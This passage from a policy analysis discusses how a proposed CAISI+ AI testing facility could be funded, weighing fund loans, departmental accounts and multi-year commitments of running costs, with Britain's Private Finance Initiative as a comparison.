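CAISI's $10 million loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace old computer systems. Unless other money replaces the loan, CAISI's funding would fall from $15 million to $10 million a year.

CAISI may also have to repay the loan. The fund required agencies to repay at least half of new loans from February 2024, and began to favour full repayment in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. Repaying half over five years would take $1 million a year, a tenth of CAISI's current appropriation, and repaying all of it would take a fifth. A loan makes sense for software that saves an agency money, but if a testing site prevents an accident, most of the savings go to other people.

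According to the House Science Committee's record, Representative Zoe Lofgren offered and then withdrew an amendment to the AI Security and Innovation Act that would have authorised money to reimburse loans.

The fund itself is unreliable. Congress gave it $1 billion in 2021, then took back $100 million in fiscal 2024. Both chambers' proposals for fiscal 2027 would add only $5 million. The Great American AI Act's money could also be at risk, because Congress can cancel even funds that never expire if an agency takes too long to spend them.

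The Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund covers one-off costs and, according to IFP, usually provides tens of millions of dollars a year. If the fund provided $40 million a year, even the cheapest version of the CAISI+ site would use almost four years' worth, leaving nothing for the rest of the department. The fund would suit design work, security approval and a power connection much better, which together could cost about $20 million if they made up a tenth of the total, as in the earlier example.

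Neither fund can pay the guards for ten years. IFP also suggests moving money within NIST's main research account, about 70 per cent of which it considers flexible. If Congress approved the administration's request, that account would hold $729 million. Running the CAISI+ site would then take more than a fifth of the flexible part every year, and other NIST laboratories would have to give up that money.

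### Committing the running costs before construction

A better safeguard is to decide who will run a site, and with what money, before anyone signs a building contract. According to Strategic Partnerships, Congress already requires the Commerce Secretary to provide an estimate for every NIST construction project above $5 million. Congress could also require a ten-year estimate of running costs, and refuse to fund construction until the agency shows which budget will cover them.

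An estimate doesn't commit Congress to provide the money, and no Congress can bind the next, but Congress can provide some money early. Since fiscal 2011, it has funded veterans' medical care a year ahead, so hospitals know their next budget and can keep working through a shutdown. Doing the same for a testing site would add nothing to its lifetime cost and would solve the problem of opening under stopgap funding.

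Britain tried a stronger commitment with the Private Finance Initiative. Companies built schools and hospitals and maintained them for 25 to 30 years in return for a fixed yearly payment. Managers couldn't skip maintenance to save money, but they couldn't easily stop paying for a building they no longer needed. The government stopped signing new deals in 2018. A contract of that length would be a poor choice for an AI site whose chips last four years and whose security standard is still a draft.

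A commitment of around five years seems more reasonable, with a review in the third year that could end it early if developers had stopped bringing models. DSIT could agree with the Treasury to raise AISI's budget from the day a site opened, and publish the figure before construction. For CAISI+, Congress could appropriate the building cost and the first two years of running costs together. That would raise the opening request from $215 million to $437 million, which would be much harder to get through Congress but would show more of the facility's true cost.
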